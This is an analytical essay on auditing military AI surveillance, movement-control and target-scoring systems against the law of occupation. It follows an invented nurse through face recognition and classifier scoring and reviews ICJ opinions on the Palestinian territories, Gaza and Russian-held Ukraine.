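# Auditing AI Systems of Population Control Against the Law of Occupation

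## Occupation law, population-control systems and audits

Occupation law is the part of the law of armed conflict that governs how a state treats foreign territory and its residents while the state's army exercises authority over it without the sovereign's consent. Lawyers call such a state the occupying power. Armies in that position have long counted residents, issued passes and searched houses. They now do much of this with population-control systems, meaning software, along with its data and operators, used to monitor residents, restrict where they may go or live, or select people to detain or attack. An audit of such a system is a documented check against stated criteria, which here come from the law. Most public evidence about these systems concerns Israel and the Palestinian territories, and a smaller amount concerns the parts of Ukraine that Russia occupies.

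### The legal texts

Three texts contain most of the rules. The oldest is the Regulations annexed to the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907, usually called the Hague Regulations. Articles 42 to 56 cover an army's authority over enemy territory, starting with the test for occupation, which is roughly whether a hostile army has actually established its authority there. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Occupied Territory* recounts that the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, held in 2004 that the Regulations had become customary law. Customary law consists of rules that states follow as a matter of legal obligation, and it binds states whether or not they signed the treaty. The Regulations therefore bind Israel, which never joined the 1907 convention.

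The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 is the longest of the three and the one auditors will cite most. Every state has ratified it, and so has Palestine. Most of its rules cover "protected persons", meaning civilians in the hands of a state whose nationality they do not hold. Palestinian villagers in the West Bank are therefore protected persons in relation to Israel, but Israeli settlers there are not. *Occupation and international humanitarian law*, a set of questions and answers from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points to Articles 27 to 34 and 47 to 78 for the occupying power's duties.

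The 1977 Additional Protocol I adds rules on the conduct of attacks, including the duty to verify that a target is military. It had 175 parties by June 2025, including Russia, Ukraine and Palestine. Israel has not signed it, and the United States signed but never ratified it. Only some of its provisions are customary law. An auditor can therefore cite the Protocol directly against Russia, but must first show that a particular rule is customary before applying it to Israel.

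None of these texts mentions a database. Zwanenburg (2026) points out in *Legal Issues Arising from the Military Use of AI-Supported Biometrics* that no treaty specifically regulates the military use of AI or of biometrics (the automated recognition of people by features such as face, fingerprint or iris). The European Union's AI Act excludes systems built exclusively for military use. Auditors therefore have to apply general rules to new tools. The International Court of Justice's view that the law of armed conflict covers past, present and future weapons, which Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary* recalls, supports this approach.

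The ICRC's Commentary on the Convention, updated in 2025, is the best guide to what the Geneva rules now mean. *Protecting civilians in good faith* (Henckaerts, 2025) describes the five years of research and consultation that preceded the update. The Commentary is authoritative but does not bind states. One passage requires that any collection of biometric data be proportionate to a legitimate purpose, but it concerns internees, people whom the army has detained for security reasons. Applying the same standard to a whole town at liberty is a reasonable extension, and an auditor should say that it is one.

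### Why an occupier has powers as well as duties

Article 43 of the Hague Regulations requires an occupier to restore public order and safety as far as possible, which includes keeping hospitals running, while respecting the laws already in force. The occupier does not become the sovereign. *Occupation and IHL*, a guide from the Swedish development organisation Diakonia, compares the occupier to a trustee, who is supposed to change as little as possible before handing the property back.

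An army that is required to keep order needs the means to do so and to protect its own soldiers. The ICRC's *International humanitarian law and policy on Occupation* therefore describes the occupying power as having rights and powers in return for its responsibilities, which may include constraints on the local population "when necessity so requires". Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention likewise permits measures of control and security. Such measures must be necessary and proportionate, which means they must serve a real need, use the least harmful means that would work, and not harm civilians out of proportion to what they achieve.

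An auditor cannot treat a checkpoint, an identity card or a face database as unlawful merely because an occupier runs it, or as lawful merely because the occupier cites security. The length of the occupation also matters. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024), an occupier's powers always rest on the assumption that occupation is temporary, and the occupier must administer the territory for the benefit of the local population. Length alone does not change an occupation's status under occupation law, but an emergency register of residents that seemed necessary in the first month arguably needs a fresh justification in the fiftieth year.

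The same opinion confirms that human rights law applies alongside these rules, particularly in occupied territory. Human rights law adds, among other things, a right to privacy, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects against "arbitrary or unlawful" interference. Where a human rights rule conflicts with a more specific rule of armed conflict, the usual view is that the specific rule prevails.

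### One resident's day

Armies use AI on residents for surveillance, movement control and selection for attack. These purposes overlap, so it helps to follow one person through all three. Mara, a nurse in an occupied town, is invented, as are the town and all figures about her.

Soldiers at a checkpoint photograph a hospital worker's face and scan her identity card on her way to work. In a step called enrolment, software turns the photograph into a template, a list of numbers describing her face, and stores it with her name and address. She could refuse, but then she would miss her shift, and Zwanenburg warns against presuming that consent is genuine when one side holds this much power.

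At noon a surveillance system films everyone who passes a camera above the market. Its software compares each face with the database, identifies Mara, and records the time and place. Nobody stops her, and she never learns of it. At four she reaches a movement-control system, a turnstile on her way home that reads her card, compares her face with the template filed under that card, checks that her permit is valid, and opens.

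In the evening, a decision-support system combines the day's records with Mara's telephone and family data and scores how closely she resembles known members of an armed group. Such software scores, ranks or flags people or places for a human who formally makes the decision. Mara's score is high, so her name appears on a soldier's screen. The soldier may dismiss it, have her watched more closely, send a patrol to arrest her, or pass her name to the officers who choose targets. In the last case, the system has contributed to selecting a person for attack.

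Each step feeds the next. If the noon camera mistakes another woman for Mara, the evening score is based partly on a walk Mara never took, and the soldier sees the score but not the camera frame. An auditor who tests only the cameras or only the scoring could easily miss this effect.

### Verification, identification and the match threshold

The turnstile and the market camera perform different tasks, even if the same software runs both. The turnstile performs verification, comparing one face with one stored template to check that Mara is the person on her card. The camera performs identification, comparing one face with every template in the database to find out who she is. With half a million people enrolled, identification takes half a million comparisons, each of which could be wrong. An error rate that is acceptable at a turnstile can therefore produce many wrong names in a search.

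Two images of the same face almost never yield identical templates, because light, angle, age and camera quality all change the numbers. The software therefore calculates a score, say between 0 and 1, for how similar two templates are, and declares a match when the score reaches a threshold that somebody has chosen.

Suppose the market image of Mara scores 0.83 against her own template and 0.74 against her sister's. With the threshold at 0.70, the software returns both women, so one match is false. At 0.80 it returns only Mara. At 0.90 it returns nobody, so it misses her. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed matches. Better software eases the trade-off, but in practice no setting removes both kinds of error.

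The threshold is therefore a policy decision as well as a technical one. A missed match at the turnstile stops a resident who is entitled to pass. A false match against a watchlist, the set of enrolled people whose match triggers an alert, may get the wrong person arrested. Any match for someone whose face is not in the database is false. An auditor would want to know who set the threshold, for which use, and whether anyone has changed it since.

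### How a classifier learns whom to flag

The evening score comes from a different kind of software, a supervised classifier, which learns to sort cases into categories from examples that people have labelled. To build one, developers collect records of people marked "member" or "not a member" of the armed group and describe each person by a few measurable features. The program starts with arbitrary weights for the features, then repeatedly scores every example, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The developers then test it on labelled examples they held back, and after that it can score people nobody has labelled.

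Take a very simple classifier with three features. Training has produced a starting value of −4 and has given a weight of 0.5 to each contact on a watchlist, 0.8 to each change of telephone in the past year, and 0.6 to each night a week away from home. Mara has five such contacts, two changes of telephone and three nights away:

z = −4 + (0.5 × 5) + (0.8 × 2) + (0.6 × 3) = 1.9

A standard formula squeezes this total into a score between 0 and 1:

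score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) ≈ 0.87

If the army flags everyone above 0.80, it flags Mara. But her five contacts are relatives of patients, and her nights away are hospital shifts. The program calculated her score correctly, but the developers gave it no feature for being a nurse. Her score of 0.87 also doesn't mean that she is 87% likely to be a member, because the score depends on how common members were among the training examples, and they are probably far rarer in the town.

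Here one can read the reasons directly from the weights. Nobody can do this with neural networks, the layered programs behind modern face recognition, which may have millions of weights.

An audit should examine the training labels as critically as the weights. An army is unlikely to have a reliable list of confirmed members and confirmed civilians. More probably, it has records of people it once arrested, people informers named, and everybody else. A classifier trained on these records learns to reproduce earlier suspicions, including mistaken ones. Zwanenburg adds that military training data are scarce, that data from past operations may not suit a new one, and that performance can drop when field conditions differ from those in training.

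### Working as designed and being lawful

A system that makes no errors can still violate occupation law. If an army programs a turnstile to refuse everyone from a village because one man there threw a grenade, the army is imposing a collective punishment, which occupation law prohibits, and greater accuracy would only make the punishment more thorough. Conversely, a mediocre face matcher may be part of a lawful procedure if soldiers treat a match only as a reason to check someone's papers.

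Accuracy is still legally relevant. A measure that fails at its purpose is hard to call necessary, and Zwanenburg argues that targeting people with an unreliable face-recognition system could breach the duties to take precautions and to distinguish civilians from fighters. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Daragh Murray in which the risk of false matches is permissible by day but unacceptable at night, so the lawfulness of using the same software would depend on the time of day. Zwanenburg also draws on Leah West's argument that the law may sometimes require an army to use face recognition where it can reduce civilian casualties. Whether it does reduce them in a given place is a question of fact that an audit can examine.

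### Who might carry out an audit

The army's own lawyers are closest to the system. The ICRC's *Protecting civilians in good faith* describes a military legal adviser drafting guidance on occupation as one typical reader of the updated Commentary. These lawyers may see the software, the orders and the logs, but they also report to the commanders whose conduct they are checking. Their formal duty to review is narrow. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers new weapons and methods of warfare, and Zwanenburg thinks biometric systems mostly fall outside it unless the army builds them into a weapon. He thinks human rights law arguably requires a broader assessment of likely consequences.

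Courts may be able to compel disclosure and can give rulings that carry legal weight, but they answer only the questions put to them. In its 2024 opinion, the International Court of Justice considered the main features of Israel's policies, found it unnecessary to establish the facts of specific incidents, and left out Israel's conduct in Gaza in response to the attack of 7 October 2023. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the opinion as a finding about a particular piece of software.

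A UN inquiry can take testimony on a large scale but depends on states for access. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission is a separate treaty body whose competence 76 states had accepted as of June 2024, according to the ICRC (2024). It is of little help with the two occupations that most of the evidence comes from, because Israel is not a party to the Protocol that created it and Russia moved in 2019 to withdraw its acceptance.

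The company that supplied the system can inspect its code and test results, but it has a commercial interest in the audit's outcome and may know little about how soldiers use the product. A human rights group usually has interviews, photographs and sometimes leaked documents, but no access to the software. It may be able to prove that soldiers turned Mara back at the turnstile, but not whether they did so because of a false match, an expired permit or an order.

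Auditors should state what they examined and what they could not, and should reach one of three findings on each legal duty: breach shown, no breach found within the stated scope, or undetermined. A human rights group with no access to the turnstile's logs might have to record "undetermined" on the accuracy of the face matching, but it could still show a breach if it obtained the order to refuse everyone from the village.

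## Establishing that occupation law applies

An auditor testing Mara's turnstile against occupation law must first show that an army was occupying her town on the day in question. The army will often deny it. In *Occupation and Other Forms of Administration of Foreign Territory*, a record of three expert meetings the ICRC held in 2008 and 2009, Ferraro (2012) notes that most occupying powers have devised arguments against applying the law while keeping control of the territory.

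### The test in Article 42

Article 42 of the Hague Regulations treats territory as occupied when it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army", and only where that authority "has been established and can be exercised". Lawyers call this "effective control", though no treaty uses the phrase. The experts at the ICRC meetings divided it into three conditions. Foreign troops must be present, they must be able to govern in place of the local authorities, and the territory's government must not have consented to their presence.

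These are questions of fact, so an army can be an occupier without declaring an occupation or setting up a formal administration. According to Ferraro, it does not need troops everywhere, and it may be enough to hold positions from which they can quickly reach the rest of the area. The number needed depends on the terrain, the population and the resistance. The occupier may also leave much of the daily government to local officials, provided it keeps ultimate responsibility. Consent takes a situation outside occupation law only if it is genuine, valid and explicit.

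Whether occupation law applies has to be decided separately for each place and date. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law recounts that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided case by case whether an army had enough control at the relevant time and place. Where defenders are still fighting for the ground, the general rules of armed conflict apply instead. The ICRC's experts agreed that Articles 27 to 34 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which include the ban on collective punishment, protect civilians during an invasion too. Russian forces began screening Ukrainian civilians in 2022 while battles for some of the same districts were still going on, so an auditor would do well to base any findings about the early screening on these articles.

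### Authority exercised, or authority that could be exercised

The main disagreement about Article 42 is whether the army must actually govern or only be able to. In 2005 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) considered whether Uganda had occupied parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo. It looked for evidence that Ugandan authority was "in fact established and exercised", which meant that Ugandan forces had to have replaced the Congolese government's authority with their own, not just stationed troops in particular places.

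The ICRC's experts unanimously rejected this reading as too narrow. One of them pointed to Denmark in the Second World War, where Germany had overwhelming military power but chose to let the Danish government keep governing. Under the 2005 test, Germany would not have been occupying Denmark. The experts also worried that an army could escape its duties to residents by declining to govern them.

The ICJ's later *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024), on the Palestinian territories, returned to the treaty's wording, under which territory is occupied where authority "has been established and can be exercised". The reading that requires only the ability to exercise authority seems better, because it follows the text and prevents an army from avoiding its duties by declining to govern. An auditor should still collect any available evidence that the army actually governs, since occupation law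 then applies on either reading.

The population-control system being audited is often good evidence that occupation law applies, because an army that issues permits, keeps the register of residents and decides who may pass a turnstile is doing what governments do. A camera on a drone is much weaker evidence, since armies also watch territory they do not control.

### The West Bank and East Jerusalem

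Occupation law applies here under both readings. Israel took the territory in 1967 and has governed it or kept ultimate control of it ever since, and the ICJ found in 2004 and again in 2024 that later events had not ended the occupation. The Oslo Accords of the 1990s handed some functions to the Palestinian Authority, but the Court held that they cannot reduce Israel's duties. Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention bars an occupier and local authorities from making agreements that deprive residents of the Convention's protection. Residents also keep that protection if the occupier annexes the territory, so Israel's claim that East Jerusalem is part of its own territory does not remove it.

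Israel's main objection concerns the treaty more than the facts. The Convention refers to occupation of the territory of a state that is party to it. El Johari explains in *Israel's use of Military AI-systems in the occupied territories of Palestine* that Israel considers the area's status unclear because it had no legitimate sovereign before 1967. On that view, the Convention does not bind Israel there, although Israel says it will voluntarily respect the "humanitarian provisions". The Levy Committee, which the government set up to look into legalising settlements, went further, concluding that occupation law as a whole does not apply to Israel's presence. In a 2019 paper, Israel's Attorney General described Palestinian sovereignty as in "abeyance".

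The ICJ rejects the argument about sovereignty. In its view, the Convention applies in any territory that a party occupies during an armed conflict with another party, and Egypt, Israel and Jordan were all parties in 1967. The UN Security Council and General Assembly take the same position.

An auditor writing for Israeli readers can avoid much of this dispute by pairing each Geneva rule with a Hague rule where one exists, because Israel's High Court accepts that the Hague Regulations bind Israel. If a turnstile blocks everyone from a village, for example, the auditor can cite Article 50 of the Regulations, which forbids general penalties for the acts of individuals, alongside Article 33 of the Convention.

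Under Article 6 of the Convention, some of its rules lapse one year after the general close of military operations, including Article 78 on detaining people without trial for security reasons. In 2004 the ICJ read this literally. In 2024 it held that the drafters had expected local authorities to be governing again within the year, and that where they are not, the occupier's duties under the Convention continue. An auditor can therefore cite the whole Convention in the West Bank, and should rely on the 2024 opinion rather than the 2004 one.

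### Russian-held Ukraine

Russia denies that it is an occupying power, arguing that a state cannot occupy its own land. It announced the annexation of Crimea in 2014 and of the Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson regions in 2022. In October 2022, 143 states voted in the UN General Assembly to declare the 2022 annexations invalid.

The Russian-held areas of Ukraine are a simpler legal case than the West Bank. Russia had recognised Ukraine's borders by treaty, so it cannot argue that the land had no sovereign. In the areas its army holds securely, Russian officials run the courts, the police and the schools, which satisfies either reading of Article 42. Requests to join Russia from officials Russia installed do not amount to Ukraine's consent, and under Article 47 residents keep their protection even after annexation.

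Occupation depends on actual control of territory, so the auditor should not rely on a state's territorial claims. In 2022 Russia claimed whole regions, including cities that its troops had never entered, and occupation law does not apply in those cities. It may, however, apply to parts of Donetsk and Luhansk that Russian-backed separatists ran before 2022. The experts in Ferraro broadly accepted that a state can occupy territory indirectly, through overall control of a local group that controls the area. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2023 that the separatist areas had been under Russian jurisdiction since May 2014. The court applied human rights law, which has its own test of control, but much of the evidence would be the same. The status of these areas before 2022 matters for audits because databases compiled under the separatists could have passed into later Russian systems.

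Whether someone counts as a protected person depends on nationality, and Russia has pressed residents of occupied territory to take its citizenship. Read literally, the definition would let an occupier shrink the protected population by issuing passports. Article 47 arguably rules this out, since it protects residents against changes that the occupier introduces. An auditor should therefore include new passport holders when counting the people a system affects.

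### Gaza after the 2005 withdrawal

Israel removed its troops and settlements from Gaza in 2005 and has argued since that it no longer occupies the territory. The Atlantic Council's *Israel claims it is no longer occupying the Gaza Strip* (2024) examines this claim. The argument for it is that Israel had no soldiers stationed there and that Hamas ran the government from 2007. Israel's Supreme Court accepted in 2008 that Israel no longer had effective control, though it found that some duties remained, partly because Gaza had come to depend on Israeli electricity.

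For the years before October 2023, Israel had considerable support for this view among specialists. Most of the ICRC's experts thought that an occupation could not continue without some troops in the territory. But one argued that an army that had established control could keep it remotely, and some would not rule out a different test for unusual cases.

In 2024 the ICJ took a position closer to this minority's. It held that physical presence is not indispensable as long as the state can enforce its authority, "including by making its physical presence felt within a reasonable time". After its 2005 withdrawal, Israel still controlled Gaza's land, sea and air borders, restricted the movement of people and goods, collected import and export taxes, and held a buffer zone inside the territory. The Court concluded that the withdrawal had not entirely released Israel from its obligations under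 occupation law, and that those obligations had remained "commensurate with the degree of its effective control".

On this approach, an auditor considers each duty separately. The Court quoted UN investigators who had found that Israel controlled the population registry for both Gaza and the West Bank, and that Palestinians could get or change an identity card only with Israeli approval. A system that uses the registry to decide who may leave Gaza would therefore fall under occupation law, while police cameras that Hamas ran in Gaza City would not. Many cases fall between these two, and Judge Cleveland, who sat on the Court, has acknowledged that it can be hard to say exactly which duties come with a given degree of control.

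Commentators disagree about whether the Court thought Gaza was still occupied after 2005. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the opinion suggests that it was, partly because the Court treated Gaza, the West Bank and East Jerusalem as a single territorial unit.

In a further opinion on 22 October 2025, the ICJ (2025) noted that a small group of participants disputed Israel's status in Gaza. It found that Israel's control had "increased significantly" since 7 October 2023, and that its duties had increased to match. As evidence of this control, it cited Israel's military hold on large parts of the territory and its complete block on aid from 2 March to 18 May 2025. The Court also found that continuing hostilities did not necessarily displace occupation law, though heavy fighting could affect what particular duties required in practice.

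Readers also disagree about whether this opinion names Israel as an occupier. Opinio Juris' *Guilty of Disloyalty to the Charter?* (2026) argues that the Court stopped short of doing so clearly, while Raphaël van Steenberghe, in the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Obligations of Israel Advisory Opinion*, thinks it did so expressly. The wording favours van Steenberghe, since the Court refers to Israel "as the occupying Power" when it discusses relief supplies for Gaza. But he doubts that the conditions for a renewed occupation were met across the whole of Gaza. He considers treating only part of it as fully occupied, but expects the boundary would have been hard to draw while the situation was changing so fast.

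### Who holds which part of Gaza in late 2026

That boundary is now easier to see, though it keeps moving. The ceasefire of October 2025 left the Israeli army holding about 53% of Gaza behind a "Yellow Line", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel now controls up to 70% of the Gaza Strip*. *IDF advances Yellow Line deeper into Gaza, Palestinian reports say* (Ben Kimon and Halabi, 2026) reports that the army held about 64% by October 2026, with two divisions and some 30 outposts. On 1 December, defence minister Israel Katz said that Israel would keep 70% as a security zone without residents or homes until Hamas disarms, according to Xinhua's *Israel says to keep control of 70 pct of Gaza as security* (2026). The army also announced that it had finished a ditch and embankment along the line in southern Gaza.

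These figures do not form a consistent series. Tahel (2026), in *ישראל השתלטה על שני שלישים מרצועת עזה במהלך הפסקת האש* ("Israel took over two thirds of the Gaza Strip during the ceasefire"), had already reported two thirds in July, more than the October figure. She also described a second, "orange line" that shifts without warning and more than 14,000 households that were effectively trapped. That same month, a resident of Gaza City told al-Mughrabi and Hajjaj (2026), in *Israel's yellow line, a shifting edge of war pushing Gazans from home*, that he was leaving a shelter for the seventh or eighth time because of evacuation orders and the line's advance. The line could move across a street between the time a camera recorded someone there and the time the auditor wrote the report. An audit of a system in Gaza therefore needs coordinates and a date for each event, and a source for where the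 line ran that day.

On either reading of Article 42, there is a strong case that Israel fully occupies the territory on its side of the line, because it has troops there, controls the main routes and decides whether anyone may live there. But if that zone is empty, most of the people whom Israeli software monitors and scores are on the other side, where Hamas still holds ground and Israel's duties are most open to dispute. An auditor has to apply the ICJ's sliding scale to them, except for displaced residents whom a system prevents from going home, because that restriction operates at the line itself, where Israel is plainly in control.

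Under the theory of indirect occupation, Israel would also occupy a district controlled by an armed group if Israel had overall control over that group. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Where Does Hamas Still Hold Territory in Gaza?* (2026) reports that a group linked to the Israeli military abducted dozens of residents from an area nominally under Hamas, and that the leader of an Israeli-backed group announced a "cleansing" of displacement camps. Backing a group that carries out raids does not meet this test. On this evidence, an auditor should record indirect occupation as undetermined.

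### Whether surveillance from a distance can amount to control

Suppose the army leaves Mara's town for a base 15 kilometres away but keeps the cameras and the register of residents, and can send a patrol to any address within half an hour. Under the ICJ's 2024 test, the occupation probably continues because the army can still enforce its authority within a reasonable time. If the army keeps the cameras but loses the road and cannot return without a battle, it knows as much about Mara as before but can no longer make her do anything at a checkpoint. Its surveillance is then espionage, which falls outside occupation law unless the army still exercises some other power over the town, such as control of its borders.

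Most legal opinion suggests that remote means alone cannot sustain an occupation. The experts in Ferraro held that air or naval power alone could not maintain one and that control of airspace did not meet the test. The Tallinn Manual, an academic guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, takes the view that such operations cannot establish or maintain an occupation by themselves but can help an army keep the authority it has.

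In *Automating occupation* (2021), a study of face recognition in the Palestinian territories, Rohan Talbot warns that the technology may entrench an occupier's control while making it "more invisible, remote and less reliant on the physical presence of troops". He cites the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem on checkpoints in Hebron, where equipment installed in 2015 completely separated soldiers from the Palestinians passing through. If he is right, a test for occupation that counts soldiers will become less and less reliable.

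Events since 2023 weaken the idea that technology lets armies do without troops. Ben Kimon and Halabi report that Israel's doctrine before October 2023 relied on intelligence and technological superiority, and that the army has since turned to holding ground. It has added about 30 battalions and extended compulsory service to 32 months. But this evidence concerns defending a border against an armed group, while Talbot is concerned with the daily control of civilians. A camera network might still help a small garrison run a town even if it failed to stop an invasion.

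The two positions are compatible because software does not itself occupy territory but can reduce the number of soldiers an army needs to maintain an occupation. An auditor should therefore not treat a smaller garrison as proof that control has weakened. The auditor should instead measure how often patrols respond to alerts, how quickly they arrive, and whether residents can ignore orders. Dispatch logs would show this best, but auditors are more likely to have residents' dated accounts of arrests and raids.

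### Auditing an occupation that is itself unlawful

The ICJ held in 2024, by eleven votes to four, that Israel's continued presence in the Palestinian territories is unlawful because Israel has annexed land and denied Palestinians self-determination. Shany and Cohen (2024) observe in *Another Brick in the Wall?* that the judges were nearly unanimous that Israel's policies were illegal but more divided on other questions. The Court also held, by twelve votes to three, that other states must not recognise the situation as legal, or aid or assist in maintaining it. The UN General Assembly then demanded that Israel leave by 18 September 2025, but Israel has not left.

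This gives critics a serious objection to the audits described here. An auditor who finds that a face-recognition checkpoint is a "necessary" security measure seems to accept that the army has a legitimate need there. Correcting the checkpoint's errors makes it cheaper to run and easier to defend in public. A foreign government that paid for the work might even be giving the assistance that the Court told states to withhold.

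The usual argument for holding unlawful occupiers to occupation law is that it protects residents from whoever controls them, and that they would be worse off if an unlawful occupier owed them less than a lawful one. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg took this view in the Hostages trial, holding that the law makes "no distinction between a lawful and an unlawful occupant" in their duties to the population. The ICJ agreed in 2024. It distinguished the rules on whether an army may be in a territory from the rules on how it must behave there, and held that Israel must follow the rules on behaviour until it leaves, because responsibility depends on effective control, not legal title.

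The reply establishes that the duties apply, but not whether a particular audit helps to maintain the occupation. That depends on who commissions the audit and what they do with it. A published finding that a turnstile keeps patients from their hospital gives residents evidence they can take to court. A consultant's work is harder to justify if it consists of quietly adjusting the match threshold for the army, even though fewer people will be wrongly stopped. The ICJ's 1971 opinion on South Africa's unlawful presence in Namibia offers the consultant some support. The Court held that refusing to recognise the situation should not harm the inhabitants, and that registrations of births, deaths and marriages, for example, remained valid. By analogy, correcting a wrong entry in a population register is easier to defend than extending the register to another town.

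The 2024 opinion also affects what an auditor may count as a security need. Article 27 of the Convention allows measures of control, but the ICJ held in 2025 that security is not a standalone exception and that any limit on an occupier's duties must rest on a specific rule. Protecting soldiers and residents from attack can meet that standard, but protecting a settlement is much harder to justify because the Court found in 2024 that the transfer of settlers violates Article 49. An auditor who follows the Court has grounds to reject settlement protection as a legitimate aim, though Israel is likely to dispute this.

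## Turning legal duties into questions an audit can answer

Once an auditor has shown that occupation law covers Mara's town, they still have to interpret its terms. The treaties oblige the army to "respect" her person, keep up "civil life" and take only "necessary" security measures, but a turnstile's log doesn't directly show whether the army has respected her. For each rule, the auditor has to work out which facts would show a breach and which records contain those facts. This is easy for some rules, but others need a lawyer or a court to make a judgement even when the measurements are very good.

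### What the articles require

The usual English translation of Article 43 of the Hague Regulations refers to "public order and safety". *Automating occupation* points out that the French original is closer to "public order and civil life", which matters because civil life includes going to work, sending children to school and visiting relatives. Article 43 requires a serious effort, so an occupier that makes one and fails has not broken it. The auditor can ask how the army's own system affected ordinary life, for instance how many clinic appointments residents missed after the turnstile opened, and what the army did when it found out.

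Article 46 of the Regulations protects residents' family honour and rights, their lives, their religious practice and their private property. Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention also gives protected persons a right in all circumstances to respect for their persons, honour, family rights, religion, and manners and customs. It requires the army to treat them humanely and protect them from violence, threats, insults and public curiosity. For Israeli readers, Article 46 is the Hague rule to cite alongside Article 27.

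Ní Aoláin (2026), in *Gender (re)balancing*, traces how the ICRC's reading of Article 27 has changed. The original Commentary of the 1950s explained honour in terms of a man's reputation, and the law long treated sexual violence against a woman as an injury to her family's standing. Under the 2025 Commentary, the protection is based on each person's dignity, and armies should consider that people of different genders have different needs and face different risks. For example, only someone of the same gender may search an internee. If male soldiers order Mara to take off her headscarf for the enrolment photograph, they may humiliate her, even though the same procedure would only take a minute of her brother's time. The rule on searches does not strictly cover photographing a resident who is not detained, but the reasoning behind it still applies.

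Article 27 also forbids "adverse distinction", particularly on grounds of race, religion or political opinion. The ICRC applies this to measures that look neutral but put a group at a disadvantage. Zwanenburg reports that researchers have repeatedly found that face recognition fails more often on women and people of colour, so a turnstile that uses the same threshold for everyone could breach the rule unintentionally. An auditor can measure the difference in error rates, but whether the army has an objective and reasonable justification for leaving it uncorrected is a legal question.

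Armies rely on the article's last paragraph, which allows "measures of control and security" that are "necessary as a result of the war" (quoted in EJIL:Talk!'s *GC IV*). The Convention does not list these measures. Just Security's *Closing Loopholes Across Time* (2026) explains that internment and assigned residence are the most severe measures allowed, under Article 78, and that checkpoints and many other measures are less severe. Residents' other rights remain in force. In its online introduction to the 2025 Commentary, the ICRC insists that the Convention never allows such exceptions "to swallow the rule".

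Article 31 prohibits physical or moral coercion of protected persons, especially to get information from them or from others. A soldier may ask Mara where her brother works, but if she has to answer to reach the hospital, the soldier is probably coercing her. It is unsettled whether a compulsory face scan also counts as getting "information". Zwanenburg mentions one interpretation of the prisoner-of-war rules that bars an army from compelling a captive to give up biometric data. A lawyer could make the same argument for civilians, but less easily, because Article 27 expressly permits measures of control over them.

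Article 33 bars an army from punishing anyone for an offence that person did not commit, and from imposing collective penalties or measures of intimidation. According to Just Security, the ICRC now interprets "penalty" broadly. The term can cover restrictions on movement, cancelled residency permits, suspended family visits, and the withdrawal of a permit that no law obliged the army to grant. A measure's purpose determines whether it is a collective penalty, even if it does little damage.

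Article 64 leaves the territory's criminal law largely in force but lets the occupying army add rules that are essential for carrying out its duties under the Convention, for orderly government or for its own security. Under Article 65, the army must publish new criminal provisions in the residents' language before applying them. An auditor would look first to these two articles for the legal basis of a surveillance programme.

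The Hague and Geneva rules barely address privacy as such, but Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, family, home or correspondence. Zwanenburg takes five conditions for permissible interference from the legal scholar Asaf Lubin: legality, necessity, proportionality, adequate safeguards and access to a remedy.

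A camera that logs Mara in a public market at noon every day needs a justification under the right to privacy, even if a soldier who happened to notice her there would not. The European Court of Human Rights, applying the similar right in its own treaty, held in *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000) that public information can fall within private life once the authorities systematically collect and store it. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it applied the right to a man whom police had allegedly traced in the Moscow underground with face recognition.

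### Weighing a security measure against its alternatives

Articles 27 and 43 and the Covenant all lead to the test of necessity and proportionality. An auditor can best apply this test by comparing the system with other ways of doing the same job.

Suppose 20,000 people a day pass Mara's checkpoint, and the army justifies the turnstile by saying that attackers could cross on borrowed cards. The auditors send volunteers through with borrowed cards 1,000 times under each of three arrangements. A soldier who compares the face with the photograph on the card catches 700. A turnstile that compares the face with a template stored only on the card's chip catches 950. The existing turnstile, which uses a central database of 50,000 faces, catches 960. The soldier wrongly stops 5 in every 10,000 rightful cardholders, and each turnstile wrongly stops 20 in every 10,000.

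The central database therefore catches ten more borrowed cards in every thousand than the chip does. If the checkpoint's records show three real attempts a year, that is one extra catch in about 33 years. For that gain, the army holds 50,000 faces, which it can also search using a camera above the market. The chip looks like the less harmful means, but a lawyer must still decide whether nearly as effective is enough, because on a strict reading the alternative must be equally effective.

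Going from the soldier to the chip is a harder choice. The chip catches 250 more borrowed cards per thousand, or about three more in four years, but it wrongly stops 30 more people a day, or nearly 11,000 a year. Which matters more depends on what the borrowers meant to do and on whether a wrong stop delays someone by a minute or makes them miss a shift. The auditor can find out how long the stops last, but no measurement can determine how many delayed nurses are acceptable for each attacker intercepted.

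The army can fairly reply that attempts are rare because the turnstile deters them. The auditor could check this against records from before the turnstile was installed, or from similar checkpoints without one. If no such records exist, the three-a-year figure is weak evidence and the auditor should present it that way.

Israel's High Court reasoned much like this in its 2004 *Beit Sourik* judgment on the route of the separation barrier. It compared the army's route with an alternative and found that the army's route added too little security to justify the much greater harm to villagers it cut off from their land. But Just Security notes that the court has combined its proportionality test with a broad reading of which security considerations are legitimate and which means are lawful. Under a broad reading, protecting settlements could again count as a legitimate aim, which the ICJ's 2024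 opinion gives auditors grounds to reject.

The answer can also change over time. Leah West, whom Zwanenburg cites, argues that the right to privacy imposes few requirements during sustained and intense violence and more as violence falls. An enrolment drive that passed the test in the month after an invasion might therefore fail it three years later, even with the same software and error rates, so auditors need to date every finding of proportionality.

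### Scenario 35 of the Cyber Law Toolkit

The Cyber Law Toolkit, hosted by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, is an online collection of invented cases with legal analysis. In September 2025 it added Scenario 35, by Tatjana Grote, on data collection in occupied territory. This account relies on *Data collection in occupied territory*, an AI-assisted summary from the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. The scenario is commentary with no legal force, but it applies most of the duties above to a single set of facts.

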